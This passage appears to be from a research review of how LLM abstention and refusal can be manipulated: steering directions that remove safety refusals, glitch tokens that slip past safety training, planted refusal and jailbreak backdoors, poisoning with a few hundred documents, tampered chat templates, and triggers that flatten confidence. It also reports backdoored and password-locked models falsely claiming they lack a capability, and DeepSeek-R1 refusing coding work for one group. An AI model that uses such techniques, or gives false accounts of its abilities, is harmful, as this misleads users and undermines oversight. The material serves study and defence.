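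Two studies from November 2026 extended this work to abstention. Lim and colleagues looked for a direction common to questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. They strengthened it in three models, which then abstained on 78 to 100 per cent of questions they had previously answered. A random direction of the same size made them abstain on at most 13 per cent. With the direction strengthened, Llama replied that there was no record of anyone who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, although Cleopatra did.

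Lim and colleagues suppressed abstention by weakening the direction. On unanswerable questions on which five models had always abstained, the abstention rate fell to between 7 and 22 per cent, depending on the model. Weakening a random direction also lowered the rate, to between 58 and 82 per cent, so part of the drop came from disturbing the model.

Weakening the abstention direction also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, even though the researchers had found the direction without using any harmful prompts. The three main models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the direction weakened, they failed to refuse 72 to 100 per cent. A reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and the share of harmful replies was 36 per cent on Qwen, 84 per cent on Llama and 94 per cent on Gemma. A developer who edits a model to make it less hesitant could therefore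 remove its safety refusals by accident.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in the part that should make the model abstain, such as an invented name in place of a real one. Changing the direction for missing knowledge or for harm affected all three kinds of abstention, while changing the direction for ambiguity affected abstention over missing knowledge but not refusals of harmful requests.

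In one of their examples, a change aimed at safety refusals also suppressed an honest expression of doubt. The researchers asked who played a character called Susie Trenton in the film "When We First Met", and the model replied that it was unsure because it couldn't recall such a character. When they weakened the harm direction, it answered that she was played by "Emily Lacey", an actress who doesn't exist.

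Both studies required access to the model's internals. Lim and colleagues state that ordinary users can't carry out their intervention through prompts, and Itai and colleagues limit the threat to models with public weights. Every prompt changes a model's internal activity, but neither study shows that an outsider's text could push it far enough in the right direction. The results matter most for people who download a model that someone else has modified.

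Neither study included a trained abstention token. Weakening an abstention direction would probably also lower the score of [IDK], because the model computes that score from the same internal activity. But [IDK]-tuned models, especially larger ones, sometimes abstain in words instead, so if an attacker suppressed only the token, a person reading the reply might still see doubt that software checking for the token missed.

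### Does evidence about harm apply to doubt?

A provider can monitor the probability of an uncertainty token such as [IDK], just as it can with a harm token. Checking at every step should therefore have the same advantage, provided that the probability of [IDK] rises at the right moments.

Models also seem to process refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety in related ways. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of closely matched prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for a nonexistent person's phone number and another for a real person's private number. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal activity. The same classifier also separated unanswerable from answerable requests with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. They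 concluded that a model first commits to refusing and settles on the reason later. If so, an attack that prevents this commitment could weaken both kinds of refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. The refusal-related directions they tested behaved like a single control for how often the model refuses, and differed mainly in the style of the refusal. For example, some made the model appeal to policy, while others made it ask for missing context.

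However, the overlap is far from complete. Son and colleagues' classifier, trained on unanswerable questions, was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on harmful ones, where guessing would give 50. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* compared the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B and, according to Lim and colleagues, found that no single dominant direction controls both behaviours.

The studies also report different degrees of similarity between the directions. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, Son and colleagues measured between 0.70 and 0.79, Lim and colleagues between 0.25 and 0.68, and Itai and colleagues 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm. The choice of prompts probably explains some of this. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that every model actually declined, so both of their directions include the act of declining, while the others selected prompts by whether the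 model should decline.

A more basic difference is that harm is usually visible in the text, while error often isn't. Instructions for a weapon are recognisable however the attacker obtained them, but a wrong dose of a medicine looks just like a right one, and the model can recognise the mistake only if it knows the correct figure. Zhang and colleagues warn that invented facts and faulty reasoning may be harder for a model to recognise than unsafe text.

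This also gives an attacker more options. Someone who wants weapon instructions needs the harmful text to remain in the reply, where it can trigger a red flag token. Someone selling a food supplement wants the model to make a confident claim, and can plant a page that appears to supply the missing evidence. The model may then no longer be uncertain, and a low probability for [IDK] would be a reasonable response to the false page, so protecting the token wouldn't help.

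Abstention may also be less closely tied to the information in a model than its developers hope. When an extra answer option made models abstain, Ling and colleagues found that the middle layers still contained the right answer and that later layers overrode it. They argue that models learn to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. If so, text that imitates the pattern of an answerable question might suppress abstention as easily as the extra option increased it, but they tested only the increase.

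[IDK] is probably more likely to share the failures of harm tokens than their successes. The informed attack got unsafe text past [RESET] in 21.0 to 27.5 per cent of cases, even though the reply contained the evidence of harm. A model often has less evidence that an answer is wrong, so a developer has little reason to expect an uncertainty token to resist a similar attack any better. The near-perfect results against prefilling are weaker evidence about [IDK], because the model may not recognise that a plausible prefilled answer is false.

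## Do badly trained tokens disturb abstention?

A model's vocabulary can contain tokens that were hardly trained. Researchers call them glitch tokens because they can make a model misread them, repeat the question or produce gibberish. An attacker might disrupt a model's decision about whether to answer by putting a glitch token in the question. The abstention token itself could also be poorly trained. The main studies of glitch tokens tested neither possibility for "I don't know" answers, but they contain some evidence about safety refusals.

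### How an entry goes untrained

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text than the one they use to train the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces glitch tokens to this mismatch. If someone's user name appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's text, it may get its own token. If the model's training text leaves out the forum where that person posted, the model never sees that token in training. The tokenizer also keeps every intermediate piece it made while assembling a long token, and those pieces may never appear alone in ordinary text.

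Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 glitch tokens in GPT-NeoX-20B, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo 7B, which uses the same tokenizer with different training data.

Most models store two vectors for each token, one for reading it and one for computing its score. Training adjusts the input vector only when the token appears in the text, so an unused one stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero. The output vector changes at every step. If $h$ is the model's internal state, $u_i$ the output vector of token $i$ and $\eta$ the step size, the score is $z_i = u_i \cdot h$. Whenever $i$ is not the right next token, a basic training step changes its output vector by

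$$\Delta u_i = -\eta\, p_i\, h$$

which lowers the score. A token that is never right only receives changes of this kind, and the model learns to give it a very low probability. It may then be unable to read the token or to write it.

An unused special token may still have been trained. Land and Bartolo found that some special tokens they expected to be untrained had apparently been trained, probably because the training data included code and guides about language models that contain the same strings, which some tokenizers convert to reserved ids. If a developer picks such a token for abstention, it could already have an unintended meaning.

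### What models do with a glitch token

Posts on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the fault in 2023 by describing strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that disrupted GPT-2 and GPT-J. Li, Liu and colleagues then studied it systematically in seven models in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They called it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 glitch tokens.

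In one case, a now-retired OpenAI model correctly answered a question about a game studio. When someone deleted a space, the studio's name became part of a single token, and the model talked about curry instead.

Li and colleagues sorted the failures into five symptoms. These are the shares for two of the models, in per cent:

| Symptom | GPT-4, repeating | GPT-4, spelling | Llama-2-7B, repeating | Llama-2-7B, spelling |
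|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 72.4 | 46.8 | 29.7 | 22.3 |
| Repeating the question or asking for clarification | 23.9 | 20.3 | 27.5 | 26.4 |
| Spelling mistake | 1.9 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Unrelated answer | 0.8 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 18.0 |
| Declining the task | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |

The first symptom involves tokens made entirely of symbols, so it provides little evidence about questions written in words. In the counting task, Li and colleagues classed every failure as an unrelated answer.

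Only GPT-4 declined, and the examples are poor evidence that glitch tokens cause abstention. In one, GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word, which suggests it had read the token correctly. In the other, it said the string was empty. The prompts also discouraged refusals by beginning the model's answer with a phrase such as "Of course!" to get around its safety training, so the models might otherwise have declined more often.

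Some abstentions may be counted in another category. When GPT-4 couldn't read one token, it replied that the question contained no string and asked for one. Li and colleagues grouped this reply with ones that echoed the prompt. Software that detects abstentions might well count a request for clarification as one, but the published shares don't separate these requests from echoes.

### Finding the faulty entries

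Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, needed an average of 27 hours per model to test every vocabulary entry in five models, so researchers look for signs that narrow the search.

Li and colleagues noticed that the vectors of glitch tokens tend to lie close together. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests which clusters contain glitch tokens. It then repeats this on the suspicious clusters until they stop changing. Li and colleagues report that GlitchHunter found 63 per cent of the glitch tokens on average, but Zhang and colleagues measured only 27 per cent on their own set of models.

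GlitchProber asks the model to repeat each token in a tenth of the vocabulary, and trains a classifier to recognise the internal activity that goes with failure. It then runs the classifier on the remaining tokens and retests every token the classifier flags. This took an hour and a half on average and found 64 per cent of the glitch tokens. It produced no false positives, but the retest guarantees that, because a glitch token is defined as one that fails the same test.

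Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write next. They measure this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. GlitchMiner begins with one token and uses the slope of $H$ to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest entropy. Among the first 2,000 tokens it tested in each of ten models, it found an average of 980 glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo's method, which looks for unusually short input vectors, found 886, and GlitchHunter found 83.

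Entropy is the closest any of these studies came to measuring confidence, but Wu and colleagues used it to find glitch tokens, not to study abstention. They removed special tokens before the search because these have a reserved function and don't represent text that users write. That reason is weak for open models whose tokenizers convert typed markers to reserved ids. Removing special tokens also means the search would skip an abstention token its developer had declared special.

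### Repairing the input

The obvious repair is to stop the tokenizer from producing a glitch token, so that the model receives the smaller pieces it is made from. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GlitchPatch* by deleting the rules that join those pieces. This fixed 37 per cent of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B, but the overall share of faulty tokens rose, because the tokenizer had needed some of the deleted tokens to build common words, which then broke.

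Their own method keeps the tokenizer and the model as they are. After the tokenizer has converted a text, GlitchPatch replaces the id of each known glitch token with the ids of well-trained tokens that spell the same characters. It chooses the replacement in advance by putting 12 test questions to the model and computing

$$U = \frac{\text{fixed}}{12} - 2\,\frac{\text{broken}}{\text{passed before}} - 0.02\,\frac{\text{added tokens}}{8}$$

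Suppose the model passed 4 of the 12 questions with the original token. A replacement that fixes 6 of the failures, causes no new ones and adds two tokens scores 0.495. If it also makes the model fail one of the 4 questions it passed before, the score drops to −0.005. GlitchPatch accepts a replacement only if it scores above 0.05 and passes separate checks.

On ten models, including versions of Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, the method fixed 85.1 per cent of the glitch tokens and cut their average share of the vocabulary from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent. No normal token got worse, because the method never replaces one. The best earlier method, which trains a small addition to the model, fixed 70.7 per cent in the same test. GlitchProber, which can also correct the model's internal activity, fixed 24.6 per cent, about half the rate reported in its own paper.

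Building the replacement table took between 20 minutes and two hours on eight A100 processors. When one request in ten contained a glitch token, replies took less than 0.1 per cent longer. However, the operator has to rebuild the table whenever the model's weights change, including when the model is taught a new abstention token.

### How common is the fault now?

The share of 14.9 per cent overstates how widespread the fault is in practice. Between 15 and 29 per cent of the glitch tokens in each model failed only the counting task, and a model that miscounts the letters in a word may still understand the word. The average share is about 8 per cent if it includes only tokens that a model failed to repeat.

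Land and Bartolo's estimate is much lower, typically 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. They mostly tested only the 2 per cent of tokens that looked most suspicious, but this explains little of the difference, because testing nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary raised the number of confirmed glitch tokens only from 175 to 191. Their criterion was also stricter. They counted a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent in every repetition prompt, while Tang and colleagues counted any reply that wasn't an exact copy.

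Glitch tokens affect few ordinary questions. In four standard benchmarks, 1.9 per cent of the questions contained one. GlitchPatch changed the input in 489 cases across the ten models. These changes turned five wrong answers into right ones and two right answers into wrong ones. The fault matters more when the answer depends on the token. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and put them in questions about names, sentences to copy and code to complete. On average, 71 per cent of the tokens caused a failure in at least one task.

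### Does an abstention token get enough training?

An abstention token starts out much like a glitch token. [IDK] began as a random vector, but Cohen and colleagues trained it along with all the model's other weights. They trained on a billion tokens of text, and each wrong guess the model made could improve [IDK]'s output vector.

Xhonneux and colleagues reused an unused special token for their red flag. If the model never had to produce that token in its original training, it had learned to give it a very low score, which the new training had to reverse. They trained on far less material, a standard set of harmful requests with 32 harmful replies to each, and 5,000 harmless examples. They also used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Unless a developer also trains the token's own vectors, those stay fixed and the added matrices have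 to raise the token's score.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained the flag as an input. In about half of the training steps, they hid the earlier conversation when the model predicted the text after the flag, so that the flag itself would carry information about the harmful text before it. [IDK]-tuning does not do this.

Both tokens worked in the larger models, so a token can work even if it starts out random or unused. The danger is too little training, or the wrong kind. For instance, the models hardly ever produced the [RESET] token until a second stage of training. A developer who stopped after the first stage would have had a safety token that did almost nothing, even without an attacker.

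GlitchPatch couldn't repair a badly trained abstention token, because it leaves special tokens alone and changes only the model's input. Such a token fails when the model should generate it.

### Glitch tokens in someone else's text

Glitch tokens can weaken safety refusals. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that these tokens got past safety training in many models, as well as commercial and moderation systems. Repairing the tokens' vectors cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 96.4 to 2.9 per cent. The researchers informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

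The later GlitchPatch experiment gives a clearer comparison, because the repair changes the token ids without changing the text. The researchers inserted a random glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests per model. On average, Mistral-7B, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-70B gave unsafe replies to 23.4 per cent of the requests before the repair and 6.1 per cent after it. The glitch tokens' ids therefore accounted for most of the unsafe replies. But the researchers counted unsafe replies, not refusals, so some of the replies counted as safe may have been gibberish. The 23.4 per cent rate was also far below the 96.4 per cent in the earlier paper, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

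Anyone who can send text can include a glitch token, and encoding special tokens as ordinary text doesn't prevent this, because most glitch tokens are ordinary vocabulary entries. A glitch token could plausibly also force or suppress an "I don't know", but this is untested. If it makes a name unreadable to the model, the model might become less certain and assign [IDK] a higher probability. But glitch tokens are rare in training text, so the model gets little practice abstaining after them during [IDK]-tuning, and it might answer a different question instead.

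The questions about names came close to testing whether badly trained tokens disturb abstention. The original models gave relevant answers to 43.7 per cent of these questions, and the repaired models to 69.3 per cent. But another language model judged only whether each reply was relevant to the name in the question, so an "I don't know" and a confident answer about something else could both count as failures. A patient who asks about a medicine and gets an "I don't know" has a reason to call the pharmacist, whereas a confident answer about something else could lead to a wrong dose.

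## Can a hidden trigger make a model refuse on cue?

A hidden trigger can make a model refuse on cue if the attacker can influence the model's training. Researchers have trained models that answer normally but usually refuse when a request contains a chosen word, phrase or topic. The triggers and refusals in these experiments were ordinary text, so it is unknown whether a backdoor would work as well on an abstention token.

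### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a malware scanner to decline whenever a file carries a certain mark. The attacker trains the model on two kinds of example. Most are ordinary files with the correct verdict. The rest carry the mark, and the reply is a refusal. Training then reduces a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{normal}} + \beta\, L_{\text{trigger}}$$

$L_{\text{normal}}$ is small when the model gives the right verdict on unmarked files, and $L_{\text{trigger}}$ is small when it refuses marked ones. The attacker chooses $\beta$ to balance the two. The mark is the only consistent difference between the two kinds of file, so the model learns to rely on it. Without the unmarked examples, the model might learn to refuse everything, and whoever installed it would notice at once.

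An attacker who only adds examples to someone else's training data can't set $\beta$, but the share of poisoned examples has much the same effect.

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that a workable backdoor must respond reliably to its trigger, leave the model's other work intact and escape notice. Refusal suits the last requirement because people are used to models occasionally declining requests.

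Someone also has to set off the trigger. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) distinguishes triggers that an ally of the attacker enters on purpose from those that an honest user sets off unknowingly, and describes the first kind as plausible for refusal backdoors. The malware author fits the first case, since they know the mark and put it in the file. But if the trigger is something honest users often type, such as a competitor's name, the attacker doesn't need to be involved after training.

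### Refusal rates with and without the trigger

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, planted refusal backdoors in four chat models. They drew 500 training instructions and 200 test instructions from a public collection of everyday requests, and counted an attack as successful if the model gave the refusal they had planted. These are the success rates with the trigger present, in per cent:

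| Trigger | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented word | 94.5 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| A phrase that names a topic | 99.0 | 90.9 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| A phrase that gives the year | 54.9 | 93.3 | 45.2 | 58.3 |
| One of the three, at random | 89.9 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 95.9 |
| All three together | 82.2 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 87.8 |

Without the trigger, the backdoored models gave the planted refusal to at most 3.5 per cent of requests. The original models gave it to about 1 per cent or fewer even with the trigger, so the trigger words did not cause this refusal before the training.

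The phrase with the year was much less reliable than the others on three of the four models. It also did badly in a different task, where Li and colleagues suspected that a number isn't distinctive enough for a model to attach a behaviour to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same phrase succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time on Llama-2-13B.

Counting only refusals that repeat the planted sentence can understate the trigger's effect. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studies students, which are models trained to imitate another model. When the trigger was present, some students produced refusals with different wording, such as that they didn't understand the question or lacked the capability to answer it. In 14 of 60 refusals by students with 1.7 billion parameters, the response described the trigger itself as a malformed or impossible input and included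 a made-up reason.

The students answered the same prompts when the trigger was missing, so their claims of incapacity were false. These false claims are closer to forced abstention than the planted sentence is. A user who reads that a model can't do a task will probably try another tool and has little reason to suspect sabotage.

### Triggers that carry over into other languages

A trigger planted in one language can work in others, as He, Wang and colleagues found in *TUBA* (2024). They trained BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on 5,000 instructions in each of 12 languages. In one language, they added a trigger sentence to a fifth of the instructions, or 1.7 per cent of all the training data, and replaced the answers with refusals. Each refusal gave a plausible reason so that users wouldn't suspect tampering. They then translated the trigger and tested it in the languages whose data they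 hadn't altered.

Poisoning any one of the main languages produced English refusals to more than 40 per cent of triggered English requests. Poisoning both Spanish and Indonesian raised the rate above 80 per cent in English, French, Portuguese, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese. Refusals in the user's own language spread less widely, probably because the model had to both recognise a translated trigger and write the refusal in that language. The attack generally transferred worst to languages missing from BLOOM's original training text.

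More capable models were more vulnerable. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, with poisoned data in French or Chinese only. After training with the Chinese data, GPT-3.5-turbo refused 88.7 per cent of triggered requests across the 12 languages, and GPT-4o refused 99.7 per cent. A model that represents the same meaning similarly in every language has presumably learned the trigger's meaning as well as its spelling. The comparison with BLOOM is less fair, because a fifth of the fine-tuning examples for the OpenAI models were poisoned, compared with 1.7 per cent for BLOOM.

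The trigger could be a name or a topic instead of a fixed sentence. On GPT-4o, a former US president's name or the general topic of sport caused a refusal almost every time, in every language tested. Honest users would set off such a trigger by asking about the subject. An attacker who wanted to stop a multilingual assistant from discussing a politician could plant the examples in a language the developer checks less carefully, and speakers of other languages would get the refusals too.

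### Are refusal backdoors harder to remove?

The evidence conflicts. Li and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from Llama-2-7B and were far more successful with refusal backdoors than with jailbreak backdoors, whose trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. Of the defenses, CROW retrains the model to process text more consistently from layer to layer, and CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens while the model writes. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent.

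| Treatment | Refusal backdoors | Jailbreak backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Training on 100 clean examples | 38.0 | 83.8 |
| CROW | 4.7 | 85.6 |
| CleanGen | 0.1 | 42.2 |

The paper's comparison gives the jailbreak backdoors a starting figure of 96.1 per cent. This appears to be a mistake, because its five starting figures are identical to those for a sentiment task in the main results. The main results give the jailbreak average as 84.2 per cent, and measured from there, two of the three treatments did not help.

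Li and colleagues think a refusal backdoor is easier to erase than a jailbreak backdoor because it always produces the same sentence, while a jailbreak backdoor has to produce a different answer to every request. The multilingual experiment is consistent with this, since each planted refusal had its own explanation and training on clean data lowered BLOOM's average rate of triggered refusals only from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent. But the experiments also differed in their models, triggers and languages, so the variety of the refusals may not be why the backdoor persisted.

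In June 2026, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, reported the opposite pattern. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal activity into thousands of separate features. For each feature $i$, they computed how much the backdoor changed its average strength $z_i$:

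$$\Delta_i = \text{average of } \left(z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

The researchers kept the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors, none of which planted refusals like those in *BackdoorLLM*. Five features were on the lists for at least two of the backdoors. The researchers then trained models on poisoned data using a method that discourages reliance on those five features. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor from 95 to 3 per cent, and of a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence from 100 per cent to zero. Refusal backdoors remained harder to suppress. The researchers suggest this is because such backdoors "likely" overlap with the model's ordinary safety and instruction-following behaviour.

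The explanation is plausible, because a chat model can already refuse and a backdoor may only need to connect the trigger to that behaviour. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it directly, and their other results are mixed. In a finished Qwen3-8B model, weakening one feature eliminated the triggered refusals, while weakening each of four others reduced them by 0 to 68 per cent. They had chosen the features using other kinds of backdoor, so the features may simply fit refusal less well, although they did fit some other backdoors that weren't used to choose them.

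The two studies also intervened at different times. Li and colleagues treated models that already had a backdoor, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues used a training method meant to stop one from forming. A refusal backdoor could be both hard to prevent and fairly easy to erase.

If the overlap is real, suppressing the features behind a planted refusal could make a model decline less often when it should, much as weakening the abstention direction reduced safety refusals in Lim and colleagues' experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the treated models with a standard multiple-choice exam, which tests knowledge and not whether a model still declines harmful or unanswerable questions. Two of the five models scored about 25 per cent with and without the treatment, no better than guessing, so for them the exam is a poor test even of knowledge.

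### How much access does an attacker need?

The attacker in *BackdoorLLM* can train a model and publish it for others to download. In the multilingual study, the attacker only contributes examples to a shared training set. An attacker with even less access could put text on the public web and hope a developer collects it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much training data such an attacker must control in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. At every size, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker needed to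 control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to attack.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length. One person could plausibly publish 250 web pages, but publishing 155,000 would be a major operation.

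The trigger in this experiment made the models write gibberish rather than refuse. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during the first stage of training, before a model learns to act as an assistant. The success of a second backdoor, which switched a model from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not an estimate of how many a refusal backdoor would need.

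The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. A refusal backdoor might respond differently, though this is a guess, because the later training itself teaches the model to refuse some requests.

An attacker may not need to train anything. A chat template usually comes as a file alongside the model, and whoever controls that file can change what the model receives without the user noticing. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in the template that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the input. The model's weights were unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack.

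The attack reached success rates of up to 100 per cent in tests on nine models. Hugging Face's checks didn't flag the altered files, and a language model asked to inspect them caught only a small fraction. These experiments made models misclassify text rather than refuse. A hidden instruction to refuse might well work too, since planted instructions often worked in Shafran and colleagues' study of older models.

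The attacker still has to get the altered file to the victim, for example by publishing a convenient copy of a popular model. A company that writes its own template, or compares the downloaded file with the original developer's version, avoids this risk. A template is easier to check than poisoned weights because it is short enough for a person to read.

### Selective refusal in a released model

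A released model can refuse requests for one group even if nobody planted a hidden trigger. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, ordinary programming tasks and varied who the code was for. The model refused 45 per cent of the time when the client was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Western models almost always wrote the code.

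CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model. The model evidently could have done the work, because its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, sometimes with pieces of code, before it gave a one-sentence refusal. An operator who saw only the final reply would not know why the model refused.

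The refusals have three possible explanations. DeepSeek may have deliberately trained the model to avoid the subject. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that helping the group might be against policy. The refusals could also be a side effect of training on political questions, which may have carried over to programming tasks that mentioned the same group. Finally, someone could have secretly planted a trigger.

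The first two explanations fit the evidence best, and both may be true. DeepSeek could have intended the model to avoid political discussion of Falun Gong without meaning it to refuse to build a website for the group. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the cause, but it suggests that another finding, that code for politically sensitive clients had more security flaws, is a side effect. For example, the share of code with severe flaws rose from 19 per cent with no client named to 27.2 per cent for an industrial control system in Tibet. A company would have little reason to train a model to write less secure code on purpose.

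Nothing in the case points to a planted trigger. A Chinese company would obviously avoid the subject, whereas a secret trigger would more likely have no visible connection to the refusal. But an attacker can also use a topic as the trigger, as in the multilingual experiment. A planted refusal to discuss a politician would look just like company policy, and an outsider might need the training records to tell them apart.

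A refusal harms the user, such as a charity that can't get its code written, whether it is a side effect or the result of a planted trigger. The difference matters more for the remedy. A developer can correct a side effect by changing its own policy or retraining the model, but a planted trigger also means that someone has tampered with the data or the weights and may have planted other triggers.

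### Triggers that stop a model from refusing

A backdoor can also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In *BackdoorLLM*, the backdoored versions of Llama-2-13B complied with an average of 10.3 per cent of harmful requests without the trigger and 89.8 per cent with it. The original model complied with about 10.5 per cent, so a safety test without the trigger would have shown nothing unusual.

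Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B during fine-tuning. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The Llama model kept refusing when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase, so a tester would need to use almost the exact trigger to discover the backdoor.

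The trigger can be in the model's own earlier reply. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) compared conversations that ended with the same harmful question and measured the model's internal activity along the refusal direction described by Arditi and colleagues. This activity was consistently weaker when an earlier reply contained the trigger. A filter that checks only the user's latest message would miss the trigger.

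Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a model that refuses by default and answers normally only when the prompt contains a password. In their example, the locked model replies that the password is wrong and falsely claims that it lacks the capability to follow the instruction. Strengthening either of two internal features unlocked the model on every test prompt without the password, so the lock offers little protection against someone who has the weights.

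These experiments all involved refusals that a developer or attacker had trained into the model, mostly refusals of harmful requests. They don't show whether a trigger could make a model answer a question when it doesn't know the answer. Such a trigger could be harder to detect, because the invented answer might look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

### Special tokens as triggers or targets

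Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 found no study that used a special token as the trigger or an abstention token as the target. Some attacks use rare tokens as triggers, but these, like most glitch tokens, are usually ordinary vocabulary entries, so encoding special tokens as ordinary text wouldn't block them. It also wouldn't block the words, names and topics used as triggers in these experiments.

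An abstention token would probably be no harder to target than a sentence. Developers already teach a model to use [refuse] by pairing the token with certain requests, and a model learns a backdoor through the same kind of pairing. If the trigger pushed the token's probability close to 1, raising the threshold would barely help.

The token could, however, make a planted refusal easier to investigate. An operator who records the probability of [refuse] for every request could look for harmless requests where it is unexpectedly high. This would work best for a trigger that honest users set off often. A trigger that only one malware author uses might appear in the records just once, too late to prevent the harm.

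## Can a model be made to look unsure while its answers stay right?

Researchers have trained models to give low confidence on chosen inputs while still picking the right answer. Software that withholds every answer below a confidence threshold will block these correct answers, and testing only the model's accuracy won't reveal the problem. An outsider could use this to disrupt a service, or an operator could use it to turn people away. The experiments used multiple-choice questions, images and tables of personal data, so they are only indirect evidence about abstention tokens.

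### A trigger that flattens the probabilities

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, software can read the probability it gives to each option. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor that evens out those probabilities when a trigger is present. They first recorded each model's own answers to 2,000 questions. Then they trained the model further, with the trigger in half of the examples, to reduce a combined loss:

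$$L = \lambda\, D(U \,\|\, P) + L_{\text{answer}}$$

$P$ stands for the model's probabilities on a question with the trigger, and $U$ gives every option the same probability. $D$ measures how far apart $P$ and $U$ are. $L_{\text{answer}}$ is small when the model still gives its original answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between $D$ and $L_{\text{answer}}$. These two terms conflict because perfectly even probabilities don't favour any option, so the attacker wants nearly even probabilities with the original answer slightly ahead.

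Suppose a question has six options, and the model normally assigns a probability of 0.90 to the right one and 0.02 to each of the others. With the trigger, it might assign 0.20 to the right one and 0.16 to each of the others. It still picks the right option, but a system that requires a probability of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

The attack success rate with a short text trigger was 100 per cent on Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 97.2 per cent on Yi-34B. Two subtler triggers, a small change in the wording before the answer and instructions rewritten in Shakespearean style, worked about as well. The backdoor was less robust on Mistral, where the success rate fell to 76.8 per cent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 57.2 per cent on medical exam questions. On the other three models, the rate was 100 per cent with the step-by-step prompt and also high on the medical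 questions.

The effect was consistent, but these rates don't show how large it was, because Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty as a success. One of their two measures was entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. In the six-option example, entropy rises from 0.49 to 1.79 when the right answer's probability drops from 0.90 to 0.20. A drop to 0.89 raises entropy to 0.52, which also counts as a success, although no sensible threshold would block that answer.

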